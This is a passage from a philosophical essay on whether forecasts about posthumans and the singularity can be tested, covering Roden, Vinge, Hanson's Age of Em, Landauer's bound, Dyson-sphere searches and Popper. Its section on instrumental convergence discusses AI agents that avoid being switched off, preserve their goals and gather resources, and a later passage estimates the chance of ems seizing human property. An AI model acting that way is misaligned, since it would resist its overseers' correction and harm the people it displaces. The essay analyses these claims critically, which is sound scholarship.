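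Roden accepts that disconnection could be partial and could take many human lifetimes. A judge would therefore need an agreed cut-off, such as the ability to last a century without human supplies. Even then, the date might become clear only in retrospect. The Notre Dame review compares this to a bridge people may not notice they are crossing until they look back from the other side.

### Reproductive isolation

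Agar, the critic of radical enhancement, proposed a more familiar criterion based on the biologist Ernst Mayr's concept of a species, which separates sexually reproducing populations by whether their members can interbreed. According to Roden, Agar would count radically enhanced people as posthuman if and only if their enhancements prevented them from breeding with everyone else. This would be fairly easy to check, because doctors could record whether mixed couples had fertile children.

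Roden objects that laboratories can already move genes between species. If clinics did so routinely, natural barriers to breeding would matter much less. The criterion also doesn't apply to beings that don't reproduce sexually, including every AI system and upload. It could give odd results even among biological humans. The criterion would classify a group as posthuman if it rearranged its chromosomes but otherwise lived like its neighbours, but not people who lived for a thousand years and could have children with anyone. It suits a slow biological divergence, where it is easier to apply than Roden's thesis.

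### "Posthuman" as a description of the present

Critical posthumanists, who work mostly in the humanities, do not use "posthuman" to name a future event. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter explains that "posthumanism" can mean either talk about a being that comes after the human or thought that comes after humanism. He uses the second sense and criticizes the belief that humans are exceptional and radically different from animals and objects.

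Katherine Hayles put the title of her 1999 book, *How We Became Posthuman*, in the past tense. For Hayles, "posthuman" marks the end of a conception of the human as an autonomous individual, which applied at best to people with enough "wealth, power and leisure" to see themselves that way (quoted in Roden 2010, *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*). Rosi Braidotti uses the word politically. On Herbrechter's account, she thinks people whom humanists never treated as fully human may already be posthuman. In *The Posthumanities in an Era of Unexpected Consequences*, Braidotti and Fuller write of a "posthuman condition" in present-day fields such as health, education and military strategy.

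The forecast "posthumans will exist by 2100" is thus already true in Hayles's sense but still open in Roden's. Much of the evidence for or against the critical posthumanists' claims is historical. For example, scholars can check whether cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control, changed how scientists described people.

There is also a real disagreement about the future. Andy Clark, a philosopher who argues that people have always absorbed tools into their thinking, concludes that to appreciate this is "to cease to believe in any posthuman future". Roden accepts the premise and builds his concept of the wide human on it, but the conclusion does not follow, because a long history of merging with tools does not show that the tools could never continue without people. According to an overview of these schools by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies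 (IEET), critical posthumanists also often dismiss mind uploading because they think it assumes a unified self that is separate from body and world. This objection is more specific, and a working upload would at least challenge it.

Herbrechter adds that nobody knows when our ancestors became human, so nobody can be sure where the process will lead or end. But a blurred boundary still leaves clear cases on either side, and everyone agrees, for example, that trilobites were not human.

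### The horizon claim

Even if observers could recognise posthumans on arrival, it might be impossible to predict anything about them beforehand. Vinge's argument for this horizon claim starts from evolution. Animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the real world. People can run "what-if's" in their heads, solving many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thinks minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. In the magazine version of his paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he calls the singularity a point where "our old models must be discarded". He expects these minds to differ from ours in kind as well as speed, because he does not think speed alone would be enough. A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would probably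 not arrive at any human insight.

Vinge put the claim more strongly in *Wired* in 1995, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point", according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database. Roden compares this with Immanuel Kant's "thing-in-itself", which is reality apart from how minds like ours represent it. Just as nothing people could represent would be the thing-in-itself, no future they could anticipate would be a post-singularity future. Read this way, the horizon claim is true by definition, so no observation could count against it.

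The claim that life after a singularity is unpredictable can be tested if it means that forecasters cannot predict it, but only if a singularity occurs. People would record probabilities now for many events after the singularity, and someone would later calculate their Brier scores. If they reliably scored better than a person who answered 0.5 to every question, the claim would be false. The questions would have to concern things that superhuman minds could affect, because anyone can predict that the Sun will keep shining.

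Vinge himself made some predictions about life after the singularity. The abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicts that, shortly after people create superhuman intelligence, "the human era will be ended". This prediction covers what follows the singularity as well as the event itself, because it would look wrong if humans were running the world again a century later. The closing section also predicts "extremely high-bandwidth networking" and minds whose parts can be copied and merged, and it suggests that some notions of ethics would still apply.

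Vinge calls ideas of this kind "best guesses", which is reasonable if he means only that most familiar models would fail, but not if he means that the future is completely unknowable. His animal analogy also supports only the milder claim. A rat could not be expected to understand public transport, as Roden observes, but a rat in a railway station might still learn when the platforms are quiet. People are far better than rats at noticing regularities in things they do not understand.

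### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky answers the horizon claim by arguing that we can become less sure of a mind's actions while becoming surer of their result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops his Deep Blue example with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you might give each 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using exactly your probabilities.

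You assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because you know Deep Blue selects moves because they help it win, which your probabilities for single moves do not capture. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

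Conversely, predictable steps can lead to an unpredictable outcome. Meteorologists can forecast the next ten minutes of weather very well, but not whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months from now. The strong horizon claim treats uncertainty about what superhuman minds would do as if it were uncertainty about everything that would result.

However, chess is an unusually favourable case for prediction, because everyone knows what Deep Blue is trying to achieve and a game can only end in a win, a loss or a draw. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in the game, but can be sure that it won't physically interfere with the board. A posthuman agent might have no such limits, and if nobody knows its goals, an observer cannot test the prediction that "it will get what it wants". Some means, such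 as gathering energy, may be useful for almost any goal and so easier to predict than the goal itself.

Predicting that the human era will end is like betting on Deep Blue only if humans and their successors have incompatible goals. An ultraintelligent machine as docile as Good hoped might win every contest and still leave people in charge.

### Learning about posthumans by making them

Roden also doubts that anyone can describe posthumans in advance, but for a reason unrelated to their intelligence. Disconnection has never happened, and he thinks it would probably be "diachronically emergent", meaning that nobody could infer the result from the starting conditions without letting the process run. Only a working prototype proves that a new technology is feasible, so people may not learn which technology leads to disconnection until it is about to do so. His example is the work of nineteenth-century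 logicians such as George Boole and Gottlob Frege, which underlies modern programming languages. No forecaster at the time could have foreseen its effects.

After the first disconnection, observers could begin to predict others of the same type. Roden concludes that people who want to evaluate posthumans have an interest in helping to create them, or in becoming posthuman themselves. He concedes that some disconnections could be very bad for humans. This seems a serious problem for his proposal, because learning by experiment makes sense only when people can recover from a bad result.

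A lack of precedent does not make an event unpredictable. Physicists had good reason to expect the first nuclear explosion in 1945 because they had a theory and had measured the relevant quantities. Roden therefore also needs the premise that no such theory covers disconnection, which is true today but may not remain so. His definition also implies that, without human help, every posthuman can meet its needs and either it or its kind can replicate.

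### Must an agent be intelligible?

Roden disagrees with Vinge on whether posthumans might be forever beyond human understanding. In 2013 he argued that humans have no essence, so there is no fixed set of things they are necessarily unable to understand. The argument is not very convincing, because on his view rats have no essence either, and they will never be able to learn number theory.

Roden's *On Reason and Spectral Machines* sets out and rejects another argument that some philosophers would use to rule out incomprehensible posthumans. Donald Davidson argued that to believe something is to hold it true, which requires understanding that one might be mistaken. A believer therefore needs the concept of a belief, and must be able to attribute true and false beliefs to others in a shared language. We say that a dog knows its master is home. But if the master is also president of the bank,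 does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Davidson thought we have no real idea how to settle such questions for a creature that can't speak.

Robert Brandom similarly holds that full agents take part in a social practice of giving and asking for reasons, and keep track of what each of them is committed and entitled to say. If this is right, posthuman agents would have to be social, reason-giving beings, however strange their bodies. Humans would then know in advance something important about every posthuman mind, and the strong horizon claim would be false. The requirement need not exclude machines. Marchettoni (2025) argues on Brandom's terms, in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, that an AI system can be a rational agent if it can take part in this practice, however complex its neural network.

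Roden replies that Brandom cannot explain what makes a community follow one rule rather than another. He uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing the person has done so far shows which rule they are following.

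The same problem affects Brandom's account of how rules could arise among creatures that have no language and only respond differently to different behaviour. A ticket-taker who opens a door might be applying the rule that ticket holders may enter, or that anyone may enter, or might be misapplying a rule that nobody may. Defining the real rule as the one a competent interpreter would recognise doesn't solve the problem, because the theory must then say what makes an interpreter competent, which is part of what it was supposed to explain. Roden concludes that "interpretable in principle" has no clear boundary and so cannot limit what posthuman minds might be like. A blog post, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), suggests that parts of Brandom's later work on Hegel respond to this problem.

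Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure, to illustrate what might lie beyond human interpretation. He assumes, with Davidson, that mental states depend on physical states but cannot be inferred from them. The agent could then never work out what it would believe or want after altering itself, so the concepts of belief and desire would be useless both to it and to humans trying to understand it. Roden treats hyperplasticity as an ideal limit and accepts that significant degrees of it may be impossible in our world.

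His reply shows at most that Davidson and Brandom have not proved that every agent must be intelligible, which leaves open whether an unintelligible agent is possible. The supply test might not depend much on intelligibility, because an observer can see that a machine gathers energy and builds copies of itself without knowing what it believes. A hyperplastic agent would be harder to detect, since it might keep no stable form and so would not maintain itself in any familiar sense. The observer might establish that something was drawing power without human help but be unable to tell whether it was one posthuman, many or none.

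## Predicting from physics, economics and selection

Anything that draws power will give off heat, and an observer can predict this without knowing whether the thing is one posthuman, many or none. Several writers base forecasts on constraints like this, which would apply to any successor to humanity, whatever its psychology. If even one such forecast holds, the strong horizon claim is false.

Physical forecasts assume the least, because they depend only on the known laws of physics continuing to hold. Economic forecasts also assume competition between many producers, and forecasts about behaviour depend on some account of what the agents want. Each added assumption makes a forecast more informative but easier to doubt.

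### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces some heat. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell's entropy is a measure of how many states it might be in. The reset cuts that number from two to one, which lowers the entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (*Heat production and error probability relation in Landauer reset at effective temperature*, 2016). Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means they absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat.

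At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, erasing one bit takes at least (1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Physicists have tested this on real memories. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two energy wells. When they erased the bit more slowly, the average heat released levelled off at Landauer's bound. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a result consistent with the bound for tiny magnets. We can test this prediction now because the same law applies to our machines as to posthuman ones.

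However, the bound applies only to erasure. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output reveals its input. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) describes an experiment in which reversible operations gave off much less heat than the bound. A posthuman civilization that computed reversibly could in principle do far more with each joule, though it would have to store its intermediate results or undo them step by step. The same paper mentions a proposal for erasing a bit without giving off heat if the energy of the system is precisely known.

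Cooling the machine also reduces the energy each erasure needs, but it makes heat harder to shed. At 30 kelvin each erasure needs a tenth as much energy as at 300. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, however, so each square metre sheds only a ten-thousandth as much. A computer that cools itself by radiating into space could therefore perform only a thousandth as many erasures per square metre each second.

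These limits still allow a lot of computation. Suppose that a brain emulation erases 10¹⁸ bits a second. At room temperature the bound requires about 0.003 watts, so the trillion persons of Bostrom's population threshold would need at least 2.9 gigawatts, the output of about three large power stations. Landauer's bound does not rule out that posthuman condition, or even imply that it would need a lot of power. The bound is more useful for predicting the progress of ordinary computers, which erase bits constantly. *Approaching Landauer's Bound* predicts that their computations per joule will stop growing around 2050, so the prediction can be checked then.

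### Designing machines that nobody can build

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, uses physical law to show what is possible as well as what is not. In what he calls exploratory engineering, a designer describes a machine that nobody can yet build and calculates whether it would work. Since nobody can find its faults by trial and error, the designer leaves wide safety margins and chooses parts that are easy to analyse over parts that would perform best. The result is a lower limit on what future technology could do.

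In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler calculated that computers with molecule-sized moving parts could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Each instruction would use enough energy to erase about 35,000 bits at Landauer's bound at room temperature, so the design is well within the limit.

Critics can challenge such a claim at once by looking for mistakes in the physics. The chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too thick to handle single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Nobody has built Drexler's computer in more than thirty years, which would count against a forecast that it would exist by now but does not count against his calculation.

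Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations in 1903 showing that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. No one could have predicted from his equations when such a rocket would be built, or that two governments would compete to build one. To predict what people or posthumans will build, a forecaster has to consider what they want and can afford as well as what physics allows.

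### The Age of Em

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, takes on that task in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that brain emulation works and applies standard economics to the society that would result. An "em" is an emulated person. Leaving aside whether emulation is feasible, his predictions depend on a chain of conditions:

- Ems can do the same work as the people they copy.
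- Running an em costs less than employing a human.
- Firms make very many copies of a small number of selected people.
- Governments and customs mostly fail to prevent this.

Hanson predicts that wages will fall to near subsistence. Suppose an em costs $1 an hour to run, including hardware, power and cooling, and can earn $10. Anyone who makes another copy gains $9 an hour, so people will keep making copies until competition between them pushes the wage down to nearly $1. Biological humans cannot live on that, so they can no longer support themselves by working. Hanson expects them to live mostly on their investments, as retired people do now, because humans would have owned everything the em economy grew from.

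His second striking prediction is that the economy will double every month. The book, as quoted in the Bet On It blog post *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, starts from a 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took equally long, or in about five weeks if the other half took ten times as long. Hanson gets a similar range, a week to a month, by extrapolating from past changes in growth rates.

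If output doubled every month, it would grow 4,096-fold in a year, whereas today's world economy takes roughly two decades to double. But ems could also think much faster than people. An em running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 83 years between doublings, so growth would seem slower to it than today's growth does to us.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and Hanson's colleague, raises ten objections in the Bet On It post. He calls monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". An economy needs more than printers, and Caplan expects zoning rules, scarce natural resources and bad luck to hold it back. If ems are bad at any crucial task, slow biological humans will have to do it. Caplan adds that almost all fantastic claims are false and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

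Hanson argues in the book, in a passage reproduced in *Hanson's Predictions* (also on Bet On It), that an em economy would be more competitive than ours and would replace inefficient equipment and arrangements more readily. This is a reason to expect faster growth, but it does not show that the economy would double every month. The printer example has the same weakness. If just one essential part took a year to obtain, the printer could not copy itself in less than a year, however quickly it made the rest. Caplan's general suspicion of fantastic claims is also weak here, because a world in which anyone can copy a skilled worker in minutes would already be fantastic. The disagreement will be easy to judge if ems ever arrive, because doubling today's growth of about 3% a year would make the economy double every twelve years, far more slowly than every month.

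Caplan also thinks that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and might use pain to motivate them. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries today almost never use pain, which suggests that it does not work well. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if treated this way but slaves cannot, and that fear of execution motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan says that at least 90% of the book's details are wrong if he is right about how ems would be chosen and treated. Hanson replies that most of the book depends little on how docile ems are.

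They may both be partly right, because the predictions do not all rest on the same premises. Docile workers would still compete with their own copies, so the wage forecast still holds, but forecasts about how ems make friends or spend their leisure might not. Caplan says there is no standard academic theory of which people would be emulated, and this makes the social forecasts much harder to trust than the wage forecast.

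The two also disagree about whether ems would leave biological humans alone. Hanson thinks they might, because both groups would depend on the same laws and financial institutions, and ems who robbed humans would put their own savings at risk. Caplan points out that ems would live through millennia in one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per human year. That figure requires about a hundred generations, since 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ is 0.39. If ems lived through only a thousand years, with generations of 25 years, the chance over those forty generations would be 18%. Both figures are alarming, but they assume that the risk stays the same in every generation.

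In a reply that Caplan quotes in a follow-up on Econlib (2016), Hanson says he offered only "a reasonable hope" and can say little about what happens after the age of em, which lasts a year or two. This makes his claim more modest and harder to refute, because the book's forecast would still stand if ems seized everything in the third year.

Some of the dispute is about words. Hanson calls humans in this world marginalized, while Caplan objects that nobody would use that word for people who owned most of the wealth. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that six of the ten objections are mainly about language. One of the six is Caplan's complaint that the book calls ems "your descendants" and says very little about biological humans. That complaint is about more than language, because whether ems are persons affects how a reader should feel about the forecast and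 what counts as income per person.

A forecast becomes less likely with each condition it depends on. If each of Hanson's four conditions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, there would be only a 24% chance of all four holding, even after someone had built a working emulation. And if other kinds of AI take over most paid work first, the age of em may never begin, in which case nobody could test the predictions. But people could test part of the reasoning sooner, because the wage argument applies to any worker that can be copied. If several firms compete to sell AI software that can do a whole task, the price of that task should fall towards the cost of running the software.

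### Do different goals lead to the same behaviour?

Hanson has some idea of what ems would want because they are copies of people. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that forecasters can predict some behaviour without knowing an agent's goals, and Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of π and one whose goal is to paint a logo on the Moon both need energy, and neither will succeed if someone switches it off. Bostrom lists five things that would help with most goals: surviving, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. If the thesis is true, we can predict some of what posthumans would do even if we don't know their goals.

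In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that having resources would be useful from the claim that pursuing them would be rational. Only the second claim predicts what an agent will do. For example, being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

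To test it, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving a random score to every way the world could turn out. The scores are the same on average for every outcome, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected score. If she has only two options, such as seizing a power grid or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

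Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. There are three possible results: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. If the values she assigns to these results are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest. She therefore keeps her desires with probability 2/3, which supports the item on Bostrom's list about preserving one's goals.

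The same reasoning favours keeping choices open. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia can either take the first or wait for the others. She takes the first only if she likes it best, so she waits with probability 9/10. Gallow also finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance. The expected score of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, and averages are less likely to be extremely high than single scores. (They are also less likely to be extremely low, but Sia never picks the worst option.)

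Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, resources, better technology or better thinking. Keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she is more likely to play if her desires are random. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

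Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In their view, an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This seems right about the moment after the change, but an agent that still wants paperclips can foresee that changing its goal will lead to fewer of them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and considers whether existing accounts can support the argument's more alarming conclusions.

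Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that the scores are unrelated. An agent that wants paperclips will give a high score to every world with many of them, and more metal will help it reach such worlds in many situations. The goals that people give to machines are usually closer to this than to a random list of world histories. Gallow accepts that training might make some desires more likely than others but sets the matter aside. So he has shown that rationality alone does not make agents seek resources, but agents with simpler goals may still do so. As he says, finding out whether they do requires evidence about what AI systems want.

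Natural selection could produce similar behaviour whatever most agents want. Suppose that a million posthumans are content with their numbers, but one copies itself every ten years, as does each of its copies. After 200 years there would be 1,048,576 of the copying kind, slightly more than all the others combined. The prediction that common posthumans will be good at gaining resources and reproducing holds only if copies inherit the habit, they have enough resources to continue, and nobody can stop them, as a world government that controlled copying could. Biologists can check the first two conditions in bacteria, but whether anyone would control posthuman reproduction is a political question.

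### Looking for older civilizations

If other civilizations reached our stage long ago, their later history would be evidence about our own future. Centauri Dreams' *New Uses for the Eschaton* (2025) cites the astronomer Charles Lineweaver's point that most Earth-like worlds in our galaxy are about two billion years older than Earth, which could have given such civilizations plenty of time.

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed searching for extraterrestrial civilizations by their waste heat, which could reveal them even if they were not trying to contact us. A civilization that wanted much more energy might surround its star with collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. However it used the energy, it would eventually have to release most of it as heat, so the star would look dimmer in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

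Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, carried out a large search of this kind. They combined data from three sky surveys on stars within 300 parsecs, or about 1,000 light years, and compared the stars' brightness at different wavelengths with 220,745 models of partial Dyson spheres. They narrowed down the sample as follows:

| Stage | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Stars within 300 parsecs | About 5 million |
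| Detected at both of the longer infrared wavelengths | About 320,000 |
| Close match to a Dyson-sphere model | 11,243 |
| Not in a dusty nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or unreliable data | 5,137 |
| Strong enough infrared signal | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

All seven were M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Suazo and colleagues stressed that it was premature to attribute the infrared light to Dyson spheres. One worry was that a distant galaxy might lie almost directly behind a star. The infrared survey's images blur together objects several arcseconds apart (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so the galaxy's light would seem to come from the star.

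Later observations have mostly confirmed this worry. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, A, B and G. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025), Ren, Garrett and Siemion found that the source near G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre. They detected no radio emission from the star, and the longer-wavelength infrared light came from the direction of the galaxy.

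In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope and found background galaxies about one arcsecond from candidates D and E. A Dyson sphere producing the observed heat would be far too small for the telescope to separate from its star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of contamination for B and C and suggestive evidence for A.

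That leaves F as the only one of the seven with no obvious contamination. This is weak evidence that F is uncontaminated, because D and E also looked clean in the archival images. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, found that the candidates otherwise seem to be ordinary M dwarfs.

### Would advanced civilizations be visible?

The futurist John Smart thinks that astronomers should not expect to find mature civilizations. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of matter and computing. He suggests that they eventually end up in something like a black hole. He would therefore expect searches for Dyson spheres to fail, but so would someone who thinks we are alone.

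Smart offers tests that could separate the two views. According to a passage reproduced in 33rd Square's *The Transcension Hypothesis* (2012), transcension may be measurable today by searches for radio and optical signals. Smart predicts that the radio and television signals leaking from a civilization's planet will always cease once it passes through its own singularity. A civilization that went on leaking signals long afterwards would contradict him. He also predicts that planets with signs of life will be rarer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilizations have already departed. Finding that such planets are just as common there as in the rest of the galaxy's habitable zone would also count against him.

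Astronomers cannot apply either test yet, because they would first have to find civilizations or living planets. Smart also allows for rare "developmental failures" that never transcend, and for brief broadcasts by immature civilizations. A defender could put any awkward discovery into one of these categories. To make the hypothesis properly falsifiable, Smart would need to say in advance how many failures, or how long a broadcast, would refute it.

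Searches that find nothing also have technical limits. Suazo and colleagues looked for structures between 100 and 700 kelvin that captured at least a tenth of a star's light, so they could have missed colder or sparser ones. They rejected variable stars, which might have excluded a swarm of very large collectors, and they discarded 328 of the 368 remaining stars because their light seemed to be blended with that of other objects. An earlier paper from the project, based on more than 100 million stars, could limit Dyson spheres to about one star in 100,000 in the most favourable case. In a galaxy of at least 100 billion stars, that limit still allows a million Dyson spheres.

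But we would learn little about our own future from even a perfect search unless we knew how many civilizations had reached our stage. Suppose someone gives a probability of 50% to the claim that civilizations like ours usually build Dyson spheres. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that no such civilization ever arose among the stars searched, and that if one did and built a sphere, the search would miss it half the time. If the claim is true, the probability of finding nothing is about 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the claim is false, it is about 1. By Bayes' rule, an empty search reduces the 50% only to 0.95/(0.95 + 1), or 49%. If we knew that a thousand civilizations had reached our stage among those stars, the same result would almost refute the claim.

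Silence also has explanations with opposite implications for us. Life may rarely begin, which would not affect our future, or civilizations may usually destroy themselves soon after reaching our stage. They may instead last for millions of years and use little energy. *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?* (Vinn, 2026) suggests that sufficiently advanced minds might not need a technological civilization.

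A confirmed Dyson sphere would be much stronger evidence, since it would prove that such a structure is possible and that somebody chose to build one. It might still be a poor guide to what usually happens. According to the astronomer David Kipping's "Eschatian Hypothesis", discussed on Centauri Dreams, the first civilization we detect may well be unusually conspicuous and near its end. Quiet civilizations that had lasted for millions of years would be harder to find.

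## The case that these forecasts are not science

Forecasts from physics, economics and selection assume that some regularity will continue into a posthuman future. Karl Popper thought that no such method could work for history as a whole, whether or not a singularity is coming. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked historicism, the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict the future. His main target was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had watched Austrian Marxists effectively welcome fascism because in their theory it was a necessary step towards the fall of capitalism.

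### Popper's argument from new knowledge

Popper's argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that supports forecasts as theoretical physics does.

Antibiotics and nuclear weapons make the first step hard to deny. The second rests on a point of logic. If a physicist in 1900 had predicted that Einstein would publish the theory of relativity in 1905, and had set out its contents, that physicist would have discovered relativity in 1900. Popper held that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. A superintelligent machine might foresee what human scientists were about to discover, but only by discovering it first, and it could not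 foresee its own next discovery.

Vinge describes the singularity as a horizon beyond which the future cannot be predicted, but Popper's argument implies that every society that is still learning faces such a horizon. If Popper is right, an unpredictable future cannot be what distinguishes a singularity.

The third step is the weak one, because new knowledge can influence history without every feature of history depending on what that knowledge turns out to be. In 1970, a mathematician with no idea how to prove the four-colour theorem could have bet that somebody would prove it by 1980, and would have won in 1976. A patent office can estimate next year's applications without knowing what any of them will describe. Landauer's bound on the heat from erasing a bit applies to computers that nobody has designed, as long as known physics holds. Hanson's claim that wages will fall if firms can copy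 workers cheaply does not require him to know how the copying will work.

The argument rules out forecasting the content of discoveries but leaves room for forecasts of their rate, their limits and their conditional effects. Forecasts of rate are the least secure of the three, because some discoveries change the rate of later ones. A forecaster who draws a smooth curve of scientific progress through the arrival of machines that do science assumes that these machines will not change the rate of progress, which may be true but cannot be established from the curve itself.

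Popper accepted conditional predictions, which he thought typical of natural science. Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because they combine conditional laws with a description of the solar system, which, unlike society, is isolated, stable and repetitive. He also thought that historicists confuse laws with trends. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He named technical progress as one of the trends that had misled people.

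Moore's law is a trend, not a law of nature. Nordmann (2008) points out in *Singular Simplicity* that it has described chips so well partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. Its success is therefore weak evidence about fields where nobody has made the same effort.

Another argument is that humanity has only its own history to go on, unless astronomers find older civilizations. Popper remarks, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, that the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Entomologists can predict this because they have seen other caterpillars do so.

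### Prediction and prophecy

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, built on Popper's argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. According to Times Higher Education's review, Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which rests rationally on present knowledge, from prophecy, which comes from an inability to imagine future knowledge. One of his examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws. By 1905, Max Planck had introduced the quantum and Einstein had published special relativity.

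Deutsch goes further than Popper. He holds that where new knowledge will significantly affect the course of events, no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome. People in 1900 gave the internet no probability, not even a low one, because they had never thought of it. This fits his opposition to Bayesianism, which Walker defines in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Deutsch, as the doctrine that it is always rational to represent beliefs as probabilities. If Deutsch is right, giving a singularity by 2045 a 10% chance is no more justified than giving it a 90% chance.

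Deutsch's position seems too strong. Nobody in 1900 could have given odds on the internet, but anyone could have given odds on whether a passenger could get from London to New York within a day by 2000, because that question describes an effect and leaves open which invention brings it about. Their odds might have been terrible, but we could find out by scoring many such questions. These scores would also test Deutsch's position, which implies that forecasters should do no better in the long run than people who guess on questions whose answers depend on new knowledge. He could attribute a few good scores to luck, but a long record of them would count against his view.

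He also thinks prophecy leans towards pessimism, because people can foresee problems but not the future knowledge that will solve them. But people also fail to foresee problems, as nobody in 1900 was worrying about nuclear weapons, so it is not obvious that prophecy is too pessimistic overall.

### When the "if" disappears

Popper and Deutsch do not rule out conditional forecasts, which the philosopher Alfred Nordmann sees as the most abused kind. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) describes a habit of speech that starts with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that needs attention now. People who speak this way introduce a future as merely possible and then treat it as inevitable within the same sentence.

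His clearest example is immortality. One can legitimately say that if people learned to stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. But enthusiasts drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality within a relevant time as complicit in murder. If the treatment has a 1% chance of existing by 2050, there is a 1% chance that people will face the question of who should get it that year.

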